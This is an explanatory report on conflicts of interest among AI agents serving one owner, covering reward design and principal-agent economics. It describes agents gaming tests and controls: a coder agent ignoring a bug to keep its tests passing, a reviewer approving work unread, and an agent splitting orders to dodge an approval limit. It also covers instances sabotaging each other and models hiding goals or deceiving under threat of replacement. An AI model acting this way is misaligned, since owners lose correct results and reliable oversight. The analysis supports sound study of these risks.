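# Hidden conflicts of interest among AI agents that serve one owner

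## One owner, several agents: what a conflict of interest means here

AI agents that serve one owner have a conflict of interest when an agent's rewards, training or instructions favour an action that harms the owner's overall goal. An AI agent is an AI model that acts over several steps, using tools, a memory or messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The owner is the person or organisation that all the agents work for. Agents assigned to one job often work toward the same goal, as their owner usually assumes. When they do not, the cause can be hard to find because nobody intended the conflict.

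For example, a firm that sells invoicing software might give four agents the job of letting its customers pay in several currencies. The orchestrator divides the job and hands out the parts. Two subagents (agents that receive part of a task from an orchestrator) write the code. The server coder works on the program that charges the customer, and the screen coder works on the page the customer sees. A reviewer reads their code and decides whether it can be released.

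A user can already switch on a team much like this one. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for its coding tool, describes a lead that assigns tasks and teammates that message one another. Each works in its own context window (the text a model has in view), and the user can pick a different model for each. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial firms for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), and found that outside coding, firms had hardly begun to connect agents on purpose by mid-2026.

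Training by reward and run-time instructions shape what such an agent does. Before the model is deployed, its developer has it attempt many tasks. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Later, when a job starts, the owner or the orchestrator writes the agent's instructions, such as "you are the reviewer, be strict". The model no longer receives rewards at that point, but it keeps the habits they produced. An agent's "interest" here means what its training and instructions push it towards, whether or not the model wants anything.

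Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models that learn to coordinate in training would replace roles written by hand into instructions. Where this happens, someone has to choose how to score each agent, and a badly chosen score is harder to spot than a badly worded instruction.

### Agreeing with the owner, wholly or in part

A system is fully cooperative when every agent ranks outcomes as the owner does. Let U(x) be the value of outcome x to the owner, and u(x) the value that a given agent in effect places on it as a result of its training and instructions. Full cooperation means that, for every agent and any two outcomes x and y, u(x) > u(y) exactly when U(x) > U(y).

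The definition is too weak unless "outcomes" includes gambles. Suppose the firm values a perfect release at 10, a decent one at 9 and a broken one at 0, while a coder's scores for them are 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the three releases the same way. But if the choice is between a certain decent release and a coin-flip between perfect and broken, the firm prefers the decent release (9 against an expected 5), while the coder gets a higher expected score from the coin-flip (5 against 1).

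A system is mixed-motive when its agents rank some outcomes the same way and others differently. Every agent on the invoicing team may score better if the software works than if it crashes, but the reviewer may also score better the more faults it reports, serious or not.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that goals worded the same way can easily look shared when they aren't. If two agents both want a prize only one can win, their goals are symmetric but not identical. Two coding agents are in this position if each is told to get its own version accepted. Hammond, Chan and colleagues define common interest by comparing the agents with one another. That isn't enough when the agents serve one owner, because four agents could agree with one another and all be wrong about what the firm wants.

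### One complaint, four causes

Suppose the new software charges some customers a hundred times too much.

The mistake could come from a lack of skill. The server coder multiplies every amount by 100 to convert it to cents, including amounts in yen, which has no cents. It would have made the same mistake working alone.

A failure between agents could be miscoordination, where the agents want the same outcome but their actions don't fit together. For example, the screen coder sends amounts in cents and the server coder reads them as euros, when either convention would have worked if both had used it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with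 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Agents can also miscoordinate because they are too alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started together on a shared project, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name.

Or it could be a conflict of interest. The server coder has found the mismatch but leaves it alone, because a repair would break two of its own tests and its training rewarded only passing tests.

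The last possibility is collusion, in which agents cooperate against the owner's wishes. The reviewer approves the server coder's work unread, the coder accepts every remark the reviewer makes, and both score well. The firm put a reviewer on the team to prevent this. In a one-owner team, collusion requires both a conflict of interest with the owner and agents that help each other.

The customer makes the same complaint in all four cases, which is a good part of why the evidence on this subject is hard to interpret. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that every agent had ample skill and knew everything its colleagues knew. The yen and cents-for-euros errors would disappear, but the coder would still protect its tests and the reviewer would still be friendly. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues expect AI to miscoordinate less as it becomes more capable, but think conflict and collusion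 may get worse as agents get better at pursuing their objectives.

*Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same division to argue that standard protocols and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion follow directly from the individual agent's incentives. That seems right about the remedies. The paper also claims that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards whatever maximises their utility, regardless of safety training. This is much less clear, because a trained model may not take an action that its reward favours. Similarly, a purchasing manager who owns shares in a supplier has a conflict of interest even in a year when he buys fairly.

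The term "misalignment" does not always imply a conflict of interest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes MAST, a classification of failures in one-owner systems, as having a class called misalignment between agents. That class covers lapses such as not asking another agent for clarification, which can happen even when the agents' interests don't differ.

### Why the owner may not see it

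Nothing looks wrong at the invoicing firm beforehand. All four agents' instructions begin with the same sentence, which tells them to let customers pay in their own currency. The coders pass their coding tests, and the reviewer finds the faults that the firm plants in sample files. The divergence comes from something the firm has not checked, perhaps a reward that somebody chose months earlier, the exercises an agent trained on, a message that only one agent has in its context, or a supplier's business.

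Economists have long studied people who delegate work under such conditions. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the economists' framework to AI agents and name three problems: hidden information (the coder knows things about its code that the firm doesn't), hidden action (the firm sees that the tests pass but not how the coder got them to pass) and conflict of interest. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, explain that agents in a team always have different information, which does no harm as long as their incentives align, because they then report truthfully. It causes problems when their goals also differ.

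Rauba and colleagues mainly consider agents that secretly pursue goals of their own, but a conflict can be hidden even when no agent does this. The firm can be unaware of the server coder's reasons even if the coder doesn't conceal them, or doesn't represent them to itself at all.

Testing the agents one at a time will not reveal the conflict either. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Running the whole team on one model may not prevent conflict, despite an argument that identical copies cannot conflict, because the copies can still receive different orders. When Anthropic told three instances of one model, each unaware of the others, to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they began to sabotage one another.

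### Five routes by which interests part

Individual rewards are the simplest source of conflict. A developer might score a reviewer agent on the faults it reports and a coding agent on its own tests. If an agent's score can rise while the firm's result gets worse, training pushes the agent toward doing so. A team reward, which gives every agent the same score for the joint result, removes this problem but allows free-riding, where an agent contributes little and still shares in the reward for the others' work.

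Faulty credit assignment can cause harm even when the developer wants to reward only joint success. A person or a formula has to work out how much each agent or each step contributed to the result. If the screen coder gets full credit for releases in which the reviewer caught all the coder's errors, the coder learns to leave the errors in.

The four agents were trained separately and had not worked together before the job began. Each has habits that were rewarded in its own training, such as finishing fast or undoing any edit it did not make itself. A habit that merely fits badly with the other agents' habits causes miscoordination, but it becomes a conflict of interest when it favours an outcome that the owner ranks lower.

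Instructions alone can create a conflict between agents, even if training did not. The firm tells the screen coder to deliver by Friday and the reviewer to approve nothing while a question is open. Both instructions are reasonable, but they conflict if a question is still open on Friday. An orchestrator can add more conflicts, because it writes the subagents' instructions and may pass on part of the task without the reason for it.

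A model rented from a supplier reflects the supplier's choices. A supplier that charges by the amount of text has some reason to want long answers, and one that sells other software has some reason to want the model to recommend it. The firm that rents the model usually cannot tell whether these interests affected the model's training, because it cannot see the rewards that were used.

These overlap a good deal in practice. A bought-in reviewer, for example, has almost certainly trained apart from the firm's own coders.

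### Why a single owner changes the question

When a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's, there is no single ranking of outcomes that both could appeal to. An outsider can ask at most that they waste nothing, and perhaps that they divide the gains fairly. Hammond and colleagues therefore define conflict, in mixed-motive settings, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The invoicing firm can simply judge outcomes by what it wants, and its reviewer has no claim to a fair share of anything. A coder and a reviewer could even reach their own Pareto frontier, each scoring as well as the other's score allows, and still produce bad software.

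The single owner also has more power to fix problems. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report covers what they call a governed setting, in which one organisation controls how every agent is set up and deployed. The agents share infrastructure and access rules inside a trusted network. An owner in that position can rewrite instructions, withdraw permissions or replace an agent, none of which a buyer can do to a seller's agent. But trust between the agents is also a weakness, because agents that take one another for colleagues are likely to check each other less than agents that meet as strangers.

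Hammond and colleagues suggest that true common interest is perhaps most likely when a single party deploys several agents on a joint task. Reid and colleagues, writing in 2025, list mixed motives among the failures to expect even under unified governance. They illustrate this with an invented retailer that has one agent to keep products in stock and another to limit the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything critical, the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and runs out of goods at random. The example is hypothetical, but a competent agent might take any of these steps to meet its target.

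Their 2026 follow-up appears to take this back. Under what it calls singular governance, it lists only miscoordination and the spread of errors as failures between agents, and it includes mixed motives only where several organisations take part. But it counts a division or even a team as an "organisation", so the retailer's two agents might now belong to two organisations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where one organisation ends and another begins. Moving that boundary does not resolve the invoicing firm's case, because one team set up all four agents and the coder and the reviewer can still have different rewards.

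Suppliers also blur the boundary. The 2026 report treats a firm and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent, which makes sense for deciding who must act when something breaks. But this also includes the vendor's interests in an agent that the firm regards as its own. Gabison and Xian note that companies selling agents mostly get the underlying models from other companies, so the people who chose the rewards may be two contracts away from the owner.

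### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can prove mathematically which reward rules guarantee that an action that is good for one agent is also good for the owner, and which do not. These proofs apply only where their assumptions hold. To find out whether agents actually learn to exploit a gap between their reward and the owner's goal, researchers need training experiments, in which they choose the rewards and observe what behavior develops.

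In behavioural tests, testers put finished models in a situation where interests clash and record what the models do. Because the testers create the clash, the results are weak evidence of how often firms create one by accident. Reid and colleagues raise another concern, about tests in general, that an agent that is greedy in a stylised game may not be greedy in a complicated negotiation over resources.

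Engineering measurements and audits instead test whether parts that work well alone work worse together, and whether a bought-in part behaves as its supplier promised. A loss of performance shows that something is wrong with the combination, but the cause could be miscoordination rather than a conflict of interest. To learn how often teams of agents fail in use, one has to observe them at work and then infer the cause from logs, where a selfish coding agent and a confused one may look alike.

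Testing remedies comes closest to separating the two. If the firm changes only the reviewer's reward and the bad approvals stop, the reward probably caused them. If the firm also gives the reviewer a clearer view of the coders' work, nobody can tell which change stopped them.

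## Theory of rewards: when a good score for one agent is good for the owner

An owner runs two customer-support agents, A and B, and wants them to close as many tickets as possible. Each agent has its own queue, with more tickets than anyone can clear in an hour. In that time, an agent can either close 3 tickets in its own queue by hand or write a script that closes 5 in the other agent's queue. The owner wants both agents to write scripts, because that closes 10 tickets in total, while working by hand closes 6. What the agents learn to do depends on how their developer scores them.

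A joint action, z, is a list of what every agent does, for example "A writes a script, B works by hand". The team objective, G(z), is the value of the result to the owner, here the total number of tickets closed. Each agent i also has a reward, g_i(z), which can depend on what all the agents did. The theory assumes that each agent picks the action that maximizes its own reward, and the problem is to find rewards that then lead to a high G.

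Suppose the developer scores each agent on the tickets closed in its own queue, whoever closes them. If B works by hand, A scores 3 by working by hand and 0 by writing a script. If B writes a script, A scores 8 by working by hand and 5 by writing a script. A therefore scores higher by hand whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both work by hand and the owner gets 6 closed tickets. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet each agent would score 5 instead of 3 if both wrote scripts.

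| A's action | B's action | Total closed | Closed in A's queue | A's difference reward (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by hand | by hand | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| by hand | script | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| script | by hand | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| script | script | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If the developer instead scores both agents on the total, A's script adds 2 to A's reward whatever B does. Both agents write scripts, and the owner gets 10 tickets.

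### Teams with a common payoff

In the common-payoff case, the owner scores every agent on the total, so g_i = G for all of them. Economists studied this case long before anyone trained AI agents this way. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, chose it as a first step towards a theory of organisations because it was "a particularly simple form of organization". Marschak and Roy Radner later wrote the standard book on it, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Team theorists ask who should decide what, who should know what, and which decision rules work best given those arrangements.

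A team in this sense can still fail if information is badly distributed among its members. The coders in the invoicing firm who disagreed about cents and euros could have been such a team. Team theory covers that kind of failure but assumes that members' objectives don't conflict. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) addressed this gap by asking how the head of an organisation could get employees with their own objectives to act as if they were a team.

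Groves compared two familiar pay schemes. Under the "paid worker" scheme, an employee gets a wage for doing the right thing and nothing otherwise. This separates good employees from bad ones, but the head has to know what everybody did and what the best decision would have been. Under profit-sharing, each employee gets a fixed sum plus a share of the organisation's result. The head needs to know only the result. But when one employee decides badly, all of them lose money, and nobody's pay shows who was at fault. (Groves also found that a unit paid on its own result may gain by misinforming the head.)

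The profit-sharing scheme rewards employees for making the right decision, at least if effort is no burden to them. For a human employee who understands the business, that may be enough. An agent in training can learn only from its scores, so a shared score that doesn't isolate the effect of its own decisions is a much bigger problem.

### Alignment and learnability

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer argue that whatever raises an agent's reward should also raise G, the score for the whole system, and that the agent should be able to see the effect of its own actions in its reward.

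Let g_i be agent i's own reward and G the owner's. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if, for any two joint actions z and z' that differ only in what agent i does, g_i(z) > g_i(z') exactly when G(z) > G(z'). They also state this in percentiles. If an agent's action beats 60% of its alternatives by its own reward, it must also beat 60% of them by G.

Factoredness is weaker than full cooperation, which requires an agent to rank all outcomes as the owner does. Factoredness requires the agent to match the owner's ranking only when its own choice can decide between the outcomes. An agent can satisfy it even if its reward doesn't depend on how well the other agents do.

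At a Nash equilibrium of a factored system, no agent can raise G by changing only its own action. G may still be below its maximum, as Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, because two agents might raise it by changing their actions together. Agents stuck at such an equilibrium have miscoordinated, but their rewards don't conflict with the owner's goal.

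Learnability is roughly a signal-to-noise ratio. It is how much g_i changes when agent i changes its action, divided by how much g_i changes when the other agents change theirs. A team reward is always factored because it equals G, but its learnability falls as the team grows.

In the ticket example, suppose that early in training every agent tosses a coin to choose between a script and handwork. Switching to a script raises the total by 2. With one colleague, the other agent's coin tosses move the total up or down by about 1, so the gain from a script is easy to notice. With 99 colleagues, their coin tosses move the total up or down by about 10, so an agent needs roughly a hundred times as many trials as it did with one colleague to learn, with the same confidence, that scripts are better. Wolpert and Tumer compare this with stock options, which tie every employee's pay to the value of the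 company but tend to work better in small companies than in large ones.

An agent that fails to learn from a team reward has no conflict of interest; it just hasn't learned which actions raise the reward. But poor learnability is an indirect source of conflict, because a developer who sees training stall will be tempted to give each agent its own score. It also means that an agent loses little reward by being idle, and experimenters have since found free-riding in language models trained on a shared reward.

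In some tasks, a reward for A can't be both factored and free of noise from B. If A's best action depends on what B is doing, a factored reward for A must also depend on B's action, which brings in some noise. The practical aim is to keep the reward factored and remove as much of the noise as possible.

### The difference reward

One reward that does this well compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent's contribution. The difference reward is

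D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default action).

Wolpert and Tumer call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

Suppose the default action in the ticket example is to do nothing, and B writes a script. The total is then 10 if A also writes a script, 8 if A works by hand, and 5 if A is idle. A's reward is the total minus what it would have been with A idle, so A gets 5 for writing a script and 3 for working by hand. These rewards are the same if B works by hand. A therefore learns to write scripts, and B's coin tosses no longer affect A's score.

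*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) gives a one-line proof that difference rewards are factored. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i actually did, so any change in its action that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. This holds for any default action. If the default were handwork instead of idleness, A would get 2 for a script and 0 for handwork, and the gap would still be 2.

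A simpler rule would score each agent on the tickets it closes itself, in either queue. That also favours scripts here, 5 against 3, but only because the two agents never go after the same ticket. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, simulated agents that do go after the same targets. Forty rovers on a 20-by-20 grid had 20 moves to collect tokens, and the most valuable tokens lay in one corner. When each rover was rewarded for the tokens it picked up, the group did worse than rovers moving at random, because they all headed for that corner. A team reward did slightly better, but the rovers learned slowly from it. Difference rewards did much better than both. As Tumer and Agogino added rovers and enlarged the grid to match, performance fell quickly under the team reward but barely suffered under difference rewards.

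The harm from the selfish reward depended on the map. When Tumer and Agogino spread moderately valuable tokens around the best ones, the selfish rovers improved considerably, because even when they all headed for the same place, they picked up plenty on the way. A badly chosen reward can therefore look fine in one test and fail in another.

Their smallest example has two agents and two tokens, worth 10 and 5. An agent rewarded for its own pickups takes the 10, which the other agent would have reached one step later, and leaves the 5 uncollected. Its difference reward for this is zero, because the team would have had the 10 anyway. If it takes the 5 instead, its difference reward is 5 and the team collects 15.

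The guarantee for difference rewards holds only when one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs. Agents that act together can raise their own rewards while lowering the total. Suppose each support agent adds a check to its script, so that the script runs only while the other agent is active, and the check slows the script from 5 tickets to 4. The total falls from 10 to 8. But if either agent were idle, the total would now be 0, so each agent's difference reward rises from 5 to 8. An agent that added the check alone would get only 4, and one that removed its check while the other kept its own would get 9, so the arrangement lasts only if each agent can count on the other. A team reward would not have favoured this collusion, because it lowers the total.

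The larger practical obstacle is knowing what the total would have been if an agent had taken a default action instead. Foerster and colleagues point out that this typically takes a simulator and a separate simulated run for each agent, and that in many applications the default action is hard to choose. Idleness is an obvious default for a support agent but much less so for an orchestrator, since the other agents would have no tasks if it were idle.

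### Dividing the whole result: the Shapley value

Difference rewards don't always add up to the team's result. Suppose A's and B's scripts would each close the same 5 tickets. Each agent gets a difference reward of 0, because the other's script would have closed those tickets anyway. The rewards add up to 0, but the team closed 5 tickets.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, always divides the result completely. Let v(S) be the result when only the agents in the group S take part. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the result rises when agent i joins. Its Shapley value is the average of those rises. For n agents,

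φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i.

With the original two scripts, A raises the total from 0 to 5 if it joins first and from 5 to 10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. If A had worked by hand, both increases would have been 3. The Shapley value equals the difference reward here because the total is the sum of the agents' separate contributions.

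*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding teams of language-model agents by Shapley value, which depends on v(S), the value each possible group S would achieve without the other agents. To find v(S), the method would replay the log of a job up to the first turn of an agent outside S. The agents in S would then continue, while the others do nothing or are replaced by a fixed reference model. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every possible group, and there are 16 groups in a team of four and 1,024 in a team of ten. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments for later.

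They argue that these rewards prevent competition, because an agent that duplicates a colleague's work gets almost no credit and one that sabotages a colleague shrinks the total reward they share. The claim about duplication is wrong for small teams. If A's and B's scripts close the same 5 tickets, A adds 5 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so it gets the average, 2.5. A therefore receives half the credit for work that B would have done without it.

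Shapley rewards can also create a conflict with the owner. Suppose B is writing its script and A has a third option, testing the script so that it closes 9 tickets instead of 5. The owner prefers that A test (total 9) rather than work by hand (total 8). A's difference reward is also higher for testing (4) than for working by hand (3). But A's Shapley value is 3 for working by hand and only 2 for testing, because testing adds nothing in the order where A joins first and has no script to test. A reviewer agent faces the same problem, since it produces nothing alone. The example assumes that absent agents do nothing. If a reference model replaced B and wrote its own script, A would earn more for testing, by an amount that depends on the reference model.

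So fairness and alignment are separate properties. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit for the result among the agents, but a developer who uses it as a training reward also needs to check which actions it favours.

### Estimating the comparison during training: COMA

Foerster and colleagues designed COMA (short for "counterfactual multi-agent") to provide the benefits of a difference reward without extra simulations or a default action. The algorithm trains an additional network called a critic. During training, the critic receives the state of the task, s, and the actions of all the agents, u, and learns to predict the team reward that will follow, Q(s, u). The agents don't need the critic after training.

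To score agent i's action, COMA subtracts a counterfactual baseline from the critic's prediction. The baseline is the average prediction over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u'_i) Q(s, u with u'_i in place of u_i).

Here π_i(u'_i) is the probability that agent i takes action u'_i. Suppose B writes a script and A currently writes one a quarter of the time. With an accurate critic, A's baseline is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 10 = 8.5. Writing a script scores 10 − 8.5 = +1.5 and working by hand scores 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, so training makes A more likely to write a script.

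Subtracting the baseline doesn't change what the agents learn to maximise, because its average effect on their learning is zero. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where each unit was an agent with a narrow field of view. COMA did better on average than other methods of the same family, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield.

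*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment, but a learned critic can be wrong. If the critic was trained on few double scripts and predicts 7 tickets from them instead of 10, A's baseline is 7.75. A script now scores −0.75 and handwork +0.25. The official reward is still the team total, but training pushes A towards the action that the owner likes less. An error in dividing credit can therefore produce a conflict even though nobody gave the agents separate goals.

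The error is harder to avoid with language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment in these models up to July 2026 and finds 56 core methods, only 4 of which are for several agents. Zhang argues that a fair comparison between two actions has to start from the same situation, and that feeding a model the text of an earlier conversation doesn't restore the files, databases or web pages it was working with.

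Logs alone may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. In a construction by Zhang, an agent acts exactly when some hidden condition holds, and every job succeeds. The logs are equally consistent with the action helping on average and with it doing harm. For example, if A writes scripts only on days when the queue is easy, and every day goes well, nobody can tell from the logs what effect the scripts had. A critic or a judge model will still produce a number, but Zhang counts such numbers as proxies unless someone has checked them against real interventions.

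### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

Developers often add extra terms to a reward to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. This helps when the real reward comes late, but the added terms can outweigh the real reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball. These bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring goals.

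In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that cannot do this to an agent learning alone. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the task, with higher numbers for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which the learner values later rewards less than earlier ones. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the rise in potential, and the agent pays it back when the potential falls. A footballer that keeps losing and regaining the ball gains nothing. If the potential is zero when the task ends, the bonuses along any route add up to −Φ(start). Every course of action gets the same total bonus, so the best one stays the best.

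Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. Shaping shifts each agent's total reward by a constant, whatever the others do, so the agent's best responses don't change, and neither do the Nash equilibria. The agents may still reach a different equilibrium, because the bonuses change what they try early in training. The paper also proves that a shaped agent behaves just like an unshaped agent that began with Φ as its estimate of how good each state is.

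They demonstrated this with a small game. One agent first chooses between a safe route, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents then pick one of two actions, and the result is 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky route and match 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so 100% of the time.

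With a bad potential, which gave the highest value to the mismatch, the agents settled on the safe route, an equilibrium of the original game. The potential had led them into mismatches early on, and they learned to avoid the risk rather than to mismatch. This counts as miscoordination under the definitions used here, because the agents' rewards still ranked the outcomes as before.

Devlin and Kudenko then replaced the potential with plain bonuses that were never subtracted later, including 10 points for taking the risky route and 30 for reaching the mismatch. A mismatch now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 points, a match 20 and the safe route 9. The agents learned to mismatch, in full agreement with each other but against the purpose of the game.

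The ticket team can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each agent gets the team reward plus a bonus of 1 point for each ticket it closes by hand in its own queue, perhaps to get training started. When B writes a script, A gets 10 points for a script and 8 + 3 = 11 for handwork. B faces the same choice, so both work by hand and the total drops to 6. With a bonus of half a point, both would still write scripts, since a script would earn 10 points and handwork 9.5. A potential-based bonus could give an agent the same 3 points during the hour but would take them back at the end.

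Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that only potential-based bonuses are safe in every game. Any other bonus that depends only on the states before and after a move may change the equilibria in some task. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, as the half-point shows, but the developer has to check.

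Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria along with good ones. If the developer scores each support agent on its own queue, no potential function will make two scripts an equilibrium. This shaping can speed up learning or affect which equilibrium the agents reach, but it can't fix a reward that already puts an agent in conflict with the owner.

Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this extension to feed estimates of each agent's contribution into training without biasing the team's objective. In practice the conditions often hold only approximately. The theorem requires the bonus and the learner to use the same discount factor, but *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1.0 for the bonus and 0.95 for the learner in most experiments. The paper reports that the mismatch hardly mattered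 in its case, and notes that no theorem guarantees an optimal result for the deep networks it trained anyway.

### Where the proofs stop

These theorems are all about rewards and assume that agents maximize them, but a trained model may do something else. A support agent that earned high scores for scripts may have learned to compare writing a script with handling the tickets by hand, or it may just have learned to write scripts. The two habits look the same in training, but they lead to different choices when the other queue has only two tickets left and writing a script would waste an hour. A factored reward therefore doesn't prove that a finished team is free of conflict.

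The theorems also take G as given. In the support team, G counts closed tickets, but the owner presumably wants customers to get answers. Suppose each script closes 5 tickets but marks 3 of them as solved without answering them. The difference reward is still 5 for a script and 3 for handwork, and every proof about it still holds. But two agents using scripts would help only 4 customers, while two working by hand would help 6, so the owner would be better off with the own-queue reward.

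## Economic theory: teams, hidden effort and the case of identical copies

The theorems about rewards assume that a developer can see and score what each agent did. Economists more often assume that the owner, whom they call the principal, can't do this. The two standard problems in that case are hidden action and hidden information, both of which Gabison and Xian find in AI agents.

Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises after the work begins, as when an employee slacks off because nobody is watching. Hidden information, or adverse selection, exists before the two sides make a deal. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer only a middling price, owners of good cars stop selling, and the average quality of the cars on the market falls. On a team of AI agents, the hidden information might be that a reviewer's training left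 it lenient towards a certain style of code.

Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A miner who works hard finds $2,000 of gold two times out of three and $500 otherwise, while a lazy miner has the opposite odds. The miner dislikes hard work as much as losing $10, so a fixed wage gives no reason to work hard. If the owner pays a bonus for the bigger find, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by a third of the bonus, so a bonus of $30 is enough. (The paper gives $100, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) With the $30 bonus, the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to $1,480 without anyone having to watch the miner.

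### From employees to AI agents

Rauba and colleagues think teams of AI agents fit this framework closely enough for engineers to use its remedies. They apply it both to an owner who delegates to agents and to an orchestrator that delegates to subagents.

A subagent works in its own context window, so what it has read stays private unless it passes it on. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can inspect them, but it is very hard to work out from them what the model will do. The model may show only part of its reasoning, or give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. An owner could in principle collect every tool call and every page that each subagent read, but a person might then need longer to check the job than to do it, and an orchestrator doing the checking could run out of room in its context window. Rauba and colleagues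 add that if monitoring took no time or effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

This part of their case is strong. Their claim that the agents' goals differ is weaker, because it relies on experiments in which models deceived people or leaked secrets after testers had set up a clash of goals or a threat of replacement. But the framework doesn't require models to acquire goals by themselves, since a badly chosen training score would be enough.

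In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) traces the divergence to the objectives that developers program. People bring their own values to a job, but in LaCroix's view an AI system has only these programmed objectives, which are never complete. LaCroix notes that an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still do something the principal doesn't want if it lacks information, though that isn't a conflict of interest.

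The remedies are harder to apply to models. The miner's bonus works because the miner wants money. The equivalent for a model is the training reward, but a firm that rents a finished model can mostly just test it and decide whether to use it. Rauba and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a contract with a model would be, but suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of hiring. A model that hides its goals to get released would then be a case of adverse selection, and one that secretly works against the owner after release would be a case of moral hazard.

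### Why people slack when they share the output

Holmstrom (1981; journal version 1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that when several people work together and can see only their joint output, no rule for dividing all of it among them will get everyone to put in the best amount of effort.

For example, let two people choose efforts e₁ and e₂. They produce e₁ + e₂, and each bears a cost of half the square of their own effort. The surplus, output minus both costs, is highest when each chooses an effort of 1, which gives 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. If they split the output equally, the first person gets

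(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2.

An extra unit of effort now brings that person only half a unit of output, so that person does best to stop at e₁ = ½. The other person does the same, and the surplus falls to 1 − ⅛ − ⅛ = 0.75. In a team of ten, each person stops at an effort of one tenth, and the surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams* why no other split would help. Since nobody can tell who slacked, a drop in output must reduce everyone's pay by enough to deter each member from slacking. In the example, each of the two members must lose a full unit of pay for every unit of lost output, for a total of two units. But if they divide exactly what they produce, their total pay falls by only one.

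The solution is to withhold some of the output from the team. For example, each person might get 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Full effort then leaves each with 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and slacking leaves them with nothing or less. Somebody outside the team has to keep the other 0.8, or the entire output if the team falls short. But it is also an equilibrium for both people to do nothing, because if one does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.6. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that such contracts don't generally work when the members dislike risk.

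### What "effort" costs a model

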